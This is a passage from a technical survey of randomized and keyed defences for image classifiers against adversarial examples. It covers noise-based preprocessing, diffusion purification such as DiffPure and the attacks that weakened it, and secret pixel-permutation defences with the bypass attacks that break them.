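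When robust accuracy is measured over all test inputs, as is usual, the trade-off depends on the attacker's budget. At a budget of 0.5, noise lowers accuracy under attack, but retraining and voting restore it, so invariance helps. At 1.5, accuracy under attack is 30.9% without a defence, 39.1% with noise but no retraining, and 36.2% after retraining, so noise helps and invariance removes some of the benefit. However, an attacker with this larger budget can push the typical input well past the midpoint, and all three accuracies are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

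Either way, perfect invariance returns the defender to the starting point. That part of the argument needs no special budget.

### Before and after fine-tuning

To test the trade-off on images, Gao and colleagues used a network with 96.9% accuracy on clean Imagenette photographs. They attacked it with a random defence in place, fine-tuned it for 30 epochs on training images transformed by the defence, and ran the same attack again. The attack took 200 steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with one random draw per step. The defended network classified each image by majority vote over 500 draws.

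One set of tests used up to six of BaRT's transformations in random order: added noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, rounding of pixel values and deletion of random frequencies. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%, whether the attacker wanted any wrong label or a particular one. Most of the resistance disappeared before clean accuracy had recovered, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have helped.

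The other set used Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. When the standard deviation was 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a particular label almost never succeeded before fine-tuning. They succeeded much more often afterwards, though fine-tuning removed less of the protection than it did with BaRT.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gives exact figures for Gaussian noise. The attacker targeted one specific wrong label and averaged over 20 draws of the noise at each of 100 steps.

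| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

In the bottom row, the network before fine-tuning is no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. The attacker fails because the network's predictions barely depend on the image, so the 0.0% does not reflect any useful protection.

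The defence looks stronger after fine-tuning. With noise of 0.50, the network has 71.1% clean accuracy and the attacker succeeds on 18.1% of images. That success rate may understate the network's vulnerability, because a longer attack might do better and forcing a particular label is harder than causing any error. Some of the resistance is probably real, though, since Ford and colleagues found that training with heavy noise moves a network's errors further from clean images. That benefit comes from the retraining and need not depend on noise at prediction time.

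The Imagenette comparison may also overstate how much protection fine-tuning removes. Averaging over draws helps an attacker most when the outputs vary widely, as they do before fine-tuning, but this attacker did not average. Part of the initial resistance may therefore come from a weak attack. Gao and colleagues justify the design on the grounds that they ran the same attack both times, but an attack can suit one network better than another. They also noticed that perturbations looked smoother on networks trained with more noise, and concluded that the training smooths the gradient, which makes it easier for an attack to follow.

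Results from Sitawarin and colleagues fit the trade-off, and also show that the loss need not be total. Their tuned random transformations, with a network trained on them, compare with an ordinary network as follows:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, random transformations | Accuracy under attack, ordinary network | Accuracy under attack, random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
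| Imagenette | 95.4% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 29.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost more clean accuracy and kept more protection, as expected if it had become less invariant. But two datasets with different image sizes and budgets are weak evidence for a general rule. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training was more robust than the random defence and slightly more accurate on clean images, at 81.9%.

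### Randomness that splits the task

On a number line an attacker can only push left or right, and the better direction is the same for every value of the noise, so knowing the draw in advance would not help. The theorem does not cover the case defenders hope for, in which different draws call for different perturbations and no single perturbation works on most of them.

A two-dimensional example, which is not from the paper, shows what a defender could gain from randomness. Suppose the defence picks one of two models at random, and both classify a certain image correctly. Model A fails if the attacker moves the image by 0.8 in one direction, and model B fails if the attacker moves it by 0.8 in a perpendicular direction. The attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Breaking both models takes a distance of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13, so the attacker has to choose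 one and succeeds half the time. The two models agree on the clean image, so the random choice affects the prediction only under attack.

Gao and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the defender divides a task into independent subproblems and uses randomness to force the attacker to solve all of them. A system that listens for spoken keywords could use separate parts of the sound spectrum, and a vision system could use separate patches of the image or several types of input. Another option is a set of models that do not share adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues offer no general method for building such defences.

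Whether splitting helps depends on what the attacker's budget limits. If it caps only the largest change in any direction, as the usual limit of 8/255 does for pixels, an attacker in the two-model example can move the image by 1 in both directions and break both models. Splitting an image into patches has the same weakness, because the attacker can alter every patch at full strength. Of the defences that Gao and colleagues cite as promising, one assumes that the attacker controls a single input source, and another assumes that the attacker controls a single patch.

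It is also unclear whether the defender should choose at random. Suppose each model's score starts at 0.8 and falls by the distance the attacker moves in that model's direction, and the model fails when its score reaches zero. If the defender adds the two scores, the attacker has to move a total of 1.6 across the two directions. A perturbation of length 1 achieves at most √2, or about 1.41, so the fixed combination never fails, while the random choice fails half the time. The independence of the models protects the image. The random choice mainly saves computation, since only one model has to run per prediction.

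*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives this saving as a reason for studying random choices among models. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a random choice to be useful and gives a method for finding the best probabilities.

Such defences are also easy to overrate. In the two-model example, the average gradient points diagonally between the two directions. An attacker who follows it moves the image by 0.71 in each direction and breaks neither model, so measured robustness under an EOT attack would be 100% when the true figure is 50%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that PGD can miss a successful perturbation in this way even for linear classifiers. Under an attack designed for them, random ensembles of deep networks were more vulnerable than single networks with standard adversarial training.

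### Attempts to separate the two effects

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested what the randomness contributes by switching it off. They reset the random seed before every prediction, so that each image received the same noise every time, then ran PGD against the fixed and random versions of several defences on CIFAR-10.

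One defence takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Its versions with and without fresh randomness became equally robust at about five copies, far fewer than the usual 100. Another defence adds noise once and then cleans up the image by moving it towards images a trained model scores as typical. Its two versions gave nearly identical results throughout. Lucas and colleagues attribute the protection to the voting and the clean-up step, both of which work without fresh randomness.

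This supports the claim that random draws add little. It does not show that a defence with stable predictions must be as weak as no defence, because a fixed processing step can change which images fool the network.

The same distinction applies to recent defences that seem to avoid the trade-off. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) reports improved robustness from adding Gaussian noise and applying a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving edges, during both training and prediction. A network trained this way learns to tolerate the noise, so by Gao and colleagues' argument, fresh noise at prediction time should contribute little. The filter and the training could still produce a real gain. Repeating the attack with fixed noise would help show whether the improvement comes from them or from the fresh noise.

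*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a defence that applies small transformations to the image, realigns the network's internal features and averages them. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 74.90% to 75.16% on ImageNet and from 93.26% to 93.64% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy alone does not refute the trade-off, because a network that already tolerates small shifts should lose nothing when it averages over them. By the same argument, it should also gain little protection against an attacker who optimises through the averaging.

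Guesmi and Shafique take a more direct approach with DRIFT, whose filters are trained to give the same predictions but have unrelated gradients. Their predictions must still differ on some altered images, because classifiers with identical predictions everywhere also have identical adversarial examples. DRIFT therefore depends on differences that appear only when someone perturbs the image. Gao and colleagues allow for this kind of exception. It is still uncertain how much this protects the model, since DRIFT's accuracy kept falling when the attacker averaged over more draws.

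Training for tolerance can even strengthen a defence if the attacker cannot compute gradients. In Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the attacker estimates the gradient by comparing the scores that the network returns for slightly different images. The defender disturbs these comparisons by adding noise to every query. Fine-tuning on noisy images lets the defender add more noise at the same clean accuracy. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues, who assume an attacker with full knowledge of the possible transformations and agree that noise hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries. Scores can also vary between queries while the predicted label stays the same, so an accurate network can still give the attacker a noisy signal.

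The sharpest dispute concerns purification, in which a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it before classification. Gao and colleagues expected their argument to apply because adding noise would reduce invariance, and removing it would restore both the invariance and the original vulnerability. They lacked the computing resources to test this. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that this explanation lacks substantial experimental support. They found that purification lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew all of the random draws. They recommend separately improving the protection that comes from randomness and the protection that comes from the clean-up.

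Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, write this separation as a formula:

measured robustness = robustness with fixed randomness + residual due to randomness

To measure the first term, they fix the random draws and attack the resulting deterministic system. The second term is the extra robustness that appears when the attacker has to work with different draws from those used in the test. They regard only the first term as genuine robustness and attribute the second to misleading gradients.

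That may be too strict. An attacker who cannot predict the draw has to find a perturbation that works on many draws, which is a real handicap as long as the draw stays secret. In the two-model example, fixing the choice of model would put robustness at zero, although a random choice defeats the best possible attack half the time. But the formula's residual combines this handicap with any failure to find the best attack, and a stronger optimiser could remove that failure without learning the draw.

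## Random purification with diffusion models

The dispute over purification centres on DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. In the original tests, it kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Later attacks reduced its accuracy to below 50%, and the accuracy of a closely related version fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew exactly which noise the defence would use.

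### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training it sees clean images with varying amounts of noise added, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts from the input image instead and goes only part of the way towards pure noise:

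1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise z to get √a · x + √(1−a) · z, where a is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards, typically for about 100 steps. In each step the model estimates the remaining noise, subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues run the noising process a tenth of the way. With the usual settings, a is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

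The amount of noise is a compromise, since too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a dog that the classifier took for a frog after the standard 100 noising steps, but recognised after 60. Using very little noise also makes the gradients easier for an attacker to compute, according to *DiffAttack* (2023).

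Nie and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for the method. They prove that adding noise never increases the statistical difference between the distributions of attacked and clean images. Because this result is about distributions, it does not guarantee that any particular image gets its correct label back. They also prove that the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. This bound allows the purified image to be farther from the clean image than the attacked image was.

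### Why it looked stronger than earlier random defences

DiffPure uses far more randomness than resizing and padding. For a CIFAR-10 image, it draws a new random number for each of the 3,072 colour values at every step, about 300,000 in total. Earlier defences with this much noise made images hard to recognise. The diffusion model repairs most of the damage, so DiffPure kept 89.02% accuracy on clean images with a classifier that was not trained on noisy ones.

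DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks it had not been prepared for. An adversarially trained network had 49.0% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its training, but only 4.8% when the attacker bent the image slightly instead of changing its colours. DiffPure had 70.0% and 55.0% in the same two tests.

Nie and colleagues also evaluated DiffPure more rigorously than usual. They computed gradients through the entire defence and averaged over 20 draws, whereas earlier purifiers had mostly been tested with BPDA or with attackers who had no gradients. DiffPure's 70.64% was about five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra training data.

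One of their own experiments pointed to a weakness. When they made the denoising steps deterministic and kept only the initial noise, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%.

### Why the gradients are costly and noisy

An attacker has to compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps. The direct method stores the intermediate results of every step, so a long chain needs more memory than most graphics cards have. There are three ways around this:

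- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the intermediate results by solving the equations of the process in the opposite direction. Memory use stays constant, but numerical errors can spoil the gradient.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes exact gradients through this shorter chain and uses them as an approximation.
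- Gradient checkpointing stores some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest. It gives exact gradients for the full chain but takes longer.

Even with enough memory, the attack is slow. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, it needs 4,000 gradients per image, each computed through about 100 runs of the diffusion model. Liu and colleagues report that such a test on 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

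The gradients are also unusually noisy, because different random draws require very different perturbations. Yuezhang and Wei attacked the same images under two fixed sets of noise, and the resulting perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.08.

### From 70.64% to 16.8%

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) was the first major re-evaluation and used a surrogate process. Liu and colleagues later computed exact gradients with checkpointing. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In every row, the defence purifies each image once, using one set of random draws per prediction. The "DDPM version" uses DiffPure's procedure with a smaller diffusion model.

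| Study | Defence | Attack | Draws averaged per step | Attacker knows the defender's draws | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 20 | No | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 200-step PGD, adjoint gradients | 20 | No | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 200-step PGD, surrogate gradients | 20 | No | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | 200-step PGD, exact gradients | 20 | No | 48.93% |
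| Liu and colleagues | DDPM version | 20-step PGD, exact gradients | 10 | No | 47.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | DDPM version | 20-step PGD, exact gradients | None needed | Yes | 16.80% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | DDPM version | PGD | None needed | Yes | 23.7% |

Lee and Kim's two rows differ only in how they computed the gradient, so inaccurate gradients accounted for more than 27 points of the apparent robustness. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left 63.60% accuracy, about 17 points more than PGD.

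The version of AutoAttack for random defences accepted a perturbation after the classifier made a single mistake. Liu and colleagues identified this as a bug that explained part of the attack's weakness. They changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one that the classifier got right least often. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as under their 20-step PGD attack.

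With exact gradients, more computation still helps the attacker. Going from 20 steps with ten draws each to 200 steps with 20 draws each lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96% to 48.93%. *ADBM* (2024), which also used exact gradients, found 45.83%. The last two results are close enough to suggest that DiffPure's accuracy against this type of attack is a little under 50%, though a different type of attack could lower it further.

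### Attacks that do more than average

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging itself weakens an attack. When different draws need different changes, the average may work on none of them, as in the earlier example with two models. Their attack concentrates on the draws where the purifier is vulnerable and ignores the others. They report that it is effective within 10 to 30 iterations and outperforms other attacks.

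*DiffBreak* (2025), by Kassis and colleagues, attributes DiffPure's apparent strength to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new random purification each time. Kassis and colleagues also question the idea that the diffusion model pulls an attacked image back towards natural ones. They prove that a gradient attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model, causing it to produce adversarial images.

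Their strongest attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes over large areas of the image. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, tested this attack on a version of DiffPure with a more modern diffusion model. The attacker averaged over 20 draws per step without knowing the defender's draws, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0%.

That zero is not comparable with the figures in the table, because the low-frequency attack limits how different the image looks, as measured by LPIPS, instead of capping the change to each colour value at 8/255. The result still shows that DiffPure's protection depends heavily on the kind of change the attacker may make, although its designers had presented resistance to unfamiliar attacks as a main advantage.

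### Giving the attacker the key

In the test that produced 16.80%, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker every random number that the defence would use. The purifier then becomes an ordinary deterministic function, and the attacker can run PGD on it without averaging. Liu and colleagues also tried revealing only part of the noise:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy of the DDPM version under attack |
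|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
| The noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

The fair comparison for 16.80% is therefore 47.27%, the same purifier's accuracy when the noise is secret. The original 70.64% was measured on a larger model under a weaker attack.

This test changes the usual threat model, in which the adaptive attacker does not know the defence's random choices. Lipton's proof also requires this secrecy. Someone who knew the permutation and the mask could concentrate all the errors in one block, but this isn't treated as an objection to the method, because it is designed to rely on a secret key.

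By that standard, the fixed-noise test gives the attacker knowledge a real attacker would not have. DiffPure draws its noise after the image arrives, so even the defender does not know it in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest one realistic exception, an attacker who knows the seed of the random number generator. A company that fixed the seed to make its results reproducible would create this risk.

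Liu and colleagues also tested whether the noise protects images when the attacker knows every possible set of noise but not which one is in use. They let the attacker average the gradients over all 128 sets. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one computed for the set in use. They conclude that no single direction of attack works on all the noise. But the attack took only one step, on 128 images, and it used the plain averaging that DiffHammer was designed to improve on. A longer or more selective attack might have found a better direction.

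On the other reading, the test shows how little protection the purifier gives apart from its randomness. Yuezhang and Wei take this view and regard standard EOT attacks as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against one set of random draws and the defender uses another. The correlation between perturbations from their EOT attack and those computed for the defender's actual noise averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.08 for two unrelated sets of noise. In their own tests, the DDPM version had 59.3% accuracy under EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise.

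The low correlation alone does not prove that EOT is failing, since even the best perturbation across many draws may differ considerably from the best one for a particular draw.

A simple inequality shows how the two tests relate. Let c(δ, r) be 1 if the defence classifies an image correctly with perturbation δ and random draws r, and 0 if it does not. Then

average over r of [ min over δ of c(δ, r) ] ≤ min over δ of [ average over r of c(δ, r) ].

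The attacker on the left sees the draws and chooses a perturbation to suit them, while the attacker on the right must choose a single perturbation before the draws. Knowing the draws can only help the attacker, so accuracy against a perfect attacker who knows the noise is a lower bound on accuracy when the noise is secret.

Real attacks are imperfect, however, so the measured 16.80% is only an upper bound on that minimum. With secret noise, the best attack that Liu and colleagues ran on the DDPM version left 41.02% accuracy, which is also an upper bound. These tests therefore do not rule out a true accuracy below 16.80% even when the noise is secret. The benefit of secrecy, which is proven in Lipton's scheme, is only estimated for purification, and a better attack could lower the estimate.

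Lucas and colleagues had earlier come to the opposite conclusion, crediting most of DiffPure's protection to the denoising. In their tests, DiffPure kept 67% robustness with a fixed seed, compared with 88% for the random version. But 88% is far above the robustness that remained under later attacks, so their attack was probably too weak to separate the effect of denoising from that of randomness.

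### What purification does to the image

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals, although the natural explanation of purification is that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the clean images was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after purification by the DDPM version. A standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same thing happened with other attacks, with random noise, with other ways of running the diffusion model and on ImageNet.

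Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. Yuezhang and Wei took many slightly altered copies of an image, on average about 1.0 from their centre. When each copy got different noise, the purified copies were about 3.3 from their centre. When all the copies got the same noise, the purifier moved them together to a new place and reduced that distance to 0.24.

This squeezing explains the protection that remains when the attacker knows the noise. If every change shrinks to about a quarter of its size, a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier as roughly 2/255, which is still enough to fool it on many images but not all. Yuezhang and Wei predicted accuracy with known noise from the amount of squeezing and the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image. For the DDPM version they predicted 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For a version with deterministic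 denoising, which squeezes less, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%.

The squeezing is uneven. A diffusion model has learned how natural images vary, and it removes changes that do not fit that pattern while leaving most of those that do. Yuezhang and Wei illustrate this with data that follow a bell curve in every direction. One small denoising step multiplies a deviation by

1 − h/σ²,

where h is the step size and σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. With h = 0.1, a deviation in a direction with variance 1 keeps 90% of its size in each step, and 59% after five steps. In a direction with variance 0.2, it keeps half in each step and only 3% after five.

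An attacker should therefore make changes that resemble natural variation. *TARO* explains the success of DiffBreak's smooth perturbations this way. A purifier removes ordinary PGD perturbations more easily because they look more like fine-grained noise.

### Making purifiers stronger

If the noise provides most of the protection, adding more should strengthen the defence. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) replaces all the remaining noise with new noise at each denoising step. In tests with PGD and EOT on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose steadily with the share of new noise. Liu and colleagues added more randomness to DiffPure's denoising and raised its accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 59.77%, but clean accuracy fell by four points.

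Gains of this kind are hard to interpret because an attack with a fixed number of draws gets weaker as the noise grows, even if effective perturbations still exist. Rerunning the attack with many more draws would help to show whether such perturbations are gone or the attack failed to find them.

Liu and colleagues prefer to improve the denoising itself by training the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise. This training raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.93% to 55.76%, and also helped the DDPM version when the attacker knew the noise. It made little difference on ImageNet, where accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 35.31% to 35.83%.

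Image compression gives better evidence that reconstructing an image can protect it without randomness. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) passed ImageNet images through learned compression models before classification. Some of these models fill in lost detail with realistic texture, such as plausible leaves on a tree. They are deterministic, so the attacker faces no hidden random draws. At a budget of 4/255, one model kept 34.5% accuracy under the best attack when set to produce realistic detail, and 16.3% when set to produce less. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 5.2%.

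Räber and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks and argue that hidden gradients do not explain the difference. But most of their attacks used only ten steps. Accuracy with the more realistic setting fell to 8.0% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and longer attacks might lower accuracy at smaller budgets too.

### Results from 2026

*TARO* reports that its own purifier and another recent one, AAOpt, remain much more robust than DiffPure under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. TARO's purifier also did well against perturbations computed for DiffPure, but this second test is weak because the attacker did not adapt to the new defence.

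Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give the attacker even less knowledge. Their attacker cannot access or query the target purifier, and instead runs PGD with EOT against a different, publicly available diffusion purifier and submits the resulting image to the target. At a budget of only 4/255, this succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. The average includes only images that all the systems had classified correctly before the attack.

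The average includes simple filters, which are easier to beat than DiffPure, and the attacked system and the target used the same classifier. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on secret noise, because a perturbation that works on several purifiers, each with its own random draws, cannot depend on knowing any particular draw. The result also weakens the case for picking a purifier at random for each image, since one perturbation may fool most of the candidates.

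## Secret pixel permutations and other keyed inputs

Unlike randomised preprocessing, keyed preprocessing does not need a model that can handle many versions of each image. The defender uses a secret key to choose one transformation, trains the model on images transformed that way, and applies the same transformation to every image the model later classifies. Since the model receives only one version of each image, the transformation can be drastic enough to make the image unrecognisable to a person. An attacker without the key cannot run their own copy of the complete system, so they cannot compute its gradients directly.

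Keyed input defences are the image defences closest to Lipton's scheme, and some use the same operation, a secret permutation. But the defender still applies the key after the attack and uses the same key for every image.

### Permuting every pixel

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed shuffling all the pixels of an image in a secret order before passing them to an otherwise standard network. The paper follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Its images have 28 × 28 pixels, so there are 784! possible orders. Specifying one takes about 6,400 bits, far too many for an attacker to guess.

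They tested the method on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The table gives error rates.

| Images | Attack | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, attacked | Keyed network, clean | Keyed network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner (Euclidean) | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST | Single gradient step | 1.0% | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
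| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner (Euclidean) | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Single gradient step | 8.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The single gradient step did more damage to the keyed networks than the Carlini–Wagner attack, although it is much weaker against ordinary networks. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different network designs. Still, one would expect this result if the perturbations were made on ordinary networks and then transferred to the keyed ones, because the Carlini–Wagner attack makes minimal changes that leave little margin on a different network. The experiments did not include an attacker who tries to learn the permutation.

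Taran and colleagues accept that an attacker who saw the permuted images could work out the key or train a replacement for the secret step. They assume that a protected server or chip would keep those images hidden.

The permutation reduces accuracy slightly on simple images but greatly on photographs. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured 65.16% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all pixels permuted, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.70% to 9.99%. As in Ivan's experiments, convolutional networks lose accuracy when a permutation scatters neighbouring pixels across the image.

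### Shuffling within small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya keep most of the image's layout by shuffling only within small blocks, a method they had introduced earlier in 2020 in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*. It divides a CIFAR-10 image into squares of, say, 4 × 4 pixels and uses a secret permutation to rearrange the 48 colour values in each square. The blocks stay in place, and the same permutation is used for every block in every image.

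Larger blocks destroy more detail, so the network becomes less accurate. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with attack success measured at a budget of 8/255 for a PGD attacker who uses a wrong key.

| Block size in pixels | Colour values per block | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 94.45% | 9.80% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 91.84% | 3.30% |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 85.12% | 4.00% |
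| 16 × 16 | 768 | 76.22% | 3.42% |

They chose 4 × 4 blocks, which have 48! possible permutations, equivalent to a key of about 203 bits. On ImageNet, this block size reduced accuracy only slightly, from 73.70% for an ordinary network to 72.41%.

AprilPyone and Kiya also tried two other transformations. Bit flipping inverts half of the values in each block, so that a dark value becomes bright, and the key determines which half. The other method encrypts half of the values instead of inverting them. They then tested all three against attackers who know the method and the network's weights but not the key:

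| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | Value encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try random keys and use the one that gives the best accuracy | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Improve a random guess by swapping entries | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Average the gradients over 30 guessed keys (EOT) | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Attack a substitute network trained with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

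Apart from the attack that broke bit flipping, these success rates are very low. EOT fails here because a keyed model uses only one key, so averaging over 30 wrong keys produces gradients for inputs that the model never receives in use. EOT works against randomised preprocessing because the defended model does receive inputs transformed by the whole range of random draws.

BPDA with the identity function has a similar problem, because a scrambled block does not look like the original.

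The swapping attack on bit flipping gets around both problems. The attacker starts with a random key and repeatedly swaps two of its entries, keeping each swap that improves the network's accuracy on a batch of images. For bit flipping, the key amounts to 48 yes-or-no choices, and each correct choice probably helps a little on its own, so the attacker can get close to the key step by step. The same search got stuck on pixel shuffling, which leaves open whether a better search would succeed.

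### Learning a substitute for the secret step

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) considers an attacker who has the classifier's trained weights and the training images, but not the key. In the paper's attack, the parametric bypass approximation, the attacker makes the rest of the system work by learning a substitute for the secret step, without looking for the key.

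Let f be the classifier with its trained weights, t the secret transformation and h a simple trainable function with parameters ψ. The real system computes f(t(x)). The attacker computes f(h(x)) and chooses ψ to minimise the average loss on ordinary labelled images:

minimise over ψ: E[ L( f(h(x)), y ) ]

The attacker trains only h and keeps the weights of f frozen. Once f(h(x)) classifies images well, the attacker can compute gradients through all of it. They run PGD on f(h(x)) and submit the resulting images to the real system, which applies t as usual.

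The attack works because the classifier's weights reflect the key. During training, the network learned which position in the scrambled block holds which part of the picture. If h puts the values in the wrong positions, the network makes mistakes, and the attacker can use the size of the loss to adjust h.

For example, a keyed version of the four-pixel linear model stores the weights 2, 1, −1 and −1 in a scrambled order. The attacker can see the weights but does not know which pixel each belongs to. The attacker can work this out from labelled images, since a brighter first pixel raises the score strongly and must therefore have the weight 2. The attacker cannot tell which −1 belongs to which of the last two pixels, but the attack darkens both, so either assignment works and a working substitute can be easier to find than the exact key.

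For block shuffling, Rusu and colleagues used a single linear layer as h and initialised it to the identity function. A layer that maps 48 values to 48 values has only 2,304 weights, and h can represent the correct answer because a permutation is a linear map. Gradient descent can also pass through mixtures of several permutations, whereas the swapping attack has to move from one complete permutation to another.

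Rusu and colleagues trained their own block-shuffling classifier on CIFAR-10, using a larger network than AprilPyone and Kiya had. Its accuracy was 96.98% on clean images and 0% under attacks computed through the bypass, both at the usual budget of 8/255 and at a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 from the original image.

AprilPyone and Kiya's test with substitute networks was also too weak. Rusu and colleagues computed perturbations on publicly available, adversarially trained networks, without using knowledge of the shuffling. One of these attacks left the shuffled model with 27.72% accuracy at 8/255.

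As the linear argument about known permutations suggests, block shuffling hides the gradients used to find adversarial examples but does not remove the examples themselves.

A secret permutation also offers little protection against an attacker who can query the system, as AprilPyone and Kiya found in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), Iijima, Shiota and Kiya cite this weakness as their reason for combining several keyed models. They still describe earlier keyed models as robust to attackers who have the weights, although the bypass had broken block shuffling two years earlier.

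### One key for every image

An attacker who has the trained weights of a keyed classifier can check each guess at the key, whereas Lipton's adversary learns nothing by trying every permutation. The network makes many more mistakes on ordinary images with a wrong key than with the right one. If the blocks have 2 × 2 pixels, there are 12!, or about 479 million, keys, and an attacker with enough computing power could test them one by one. Blocks of 4 × 4 pixels have too many keys to test this way, but that does not stop an attacker who can improve a partly correct guess.

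Lipton's sender also uses each key only once, whereas a keyed classifier uses the same key for every block of every image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so the 50,000 training images contain 3.2 million blocks, all scrambled with the same permutation. The network can learn from scrambled blocks only because of this repetition, which also puts information about the key into the weights.

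A fresh key for each image would remove that information, but it would have the same drawback as a fresh permutation of the whole image. The network would lose the order of the values in each block unless it adapted to the key, in which case it would be as easy to attack as before.

The defender can change the key periodically, but has to retrain the network each time. Taran and colleagues recommend a separate key and classifier for each device, such as each self-driving car. An attacker who learned a substitute for one car's secret step would have to start again for the next, though perturbations made for one car might still fool others. This approach requires more training, and each car still applies the same permutation to every image it sees.

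### LINAC

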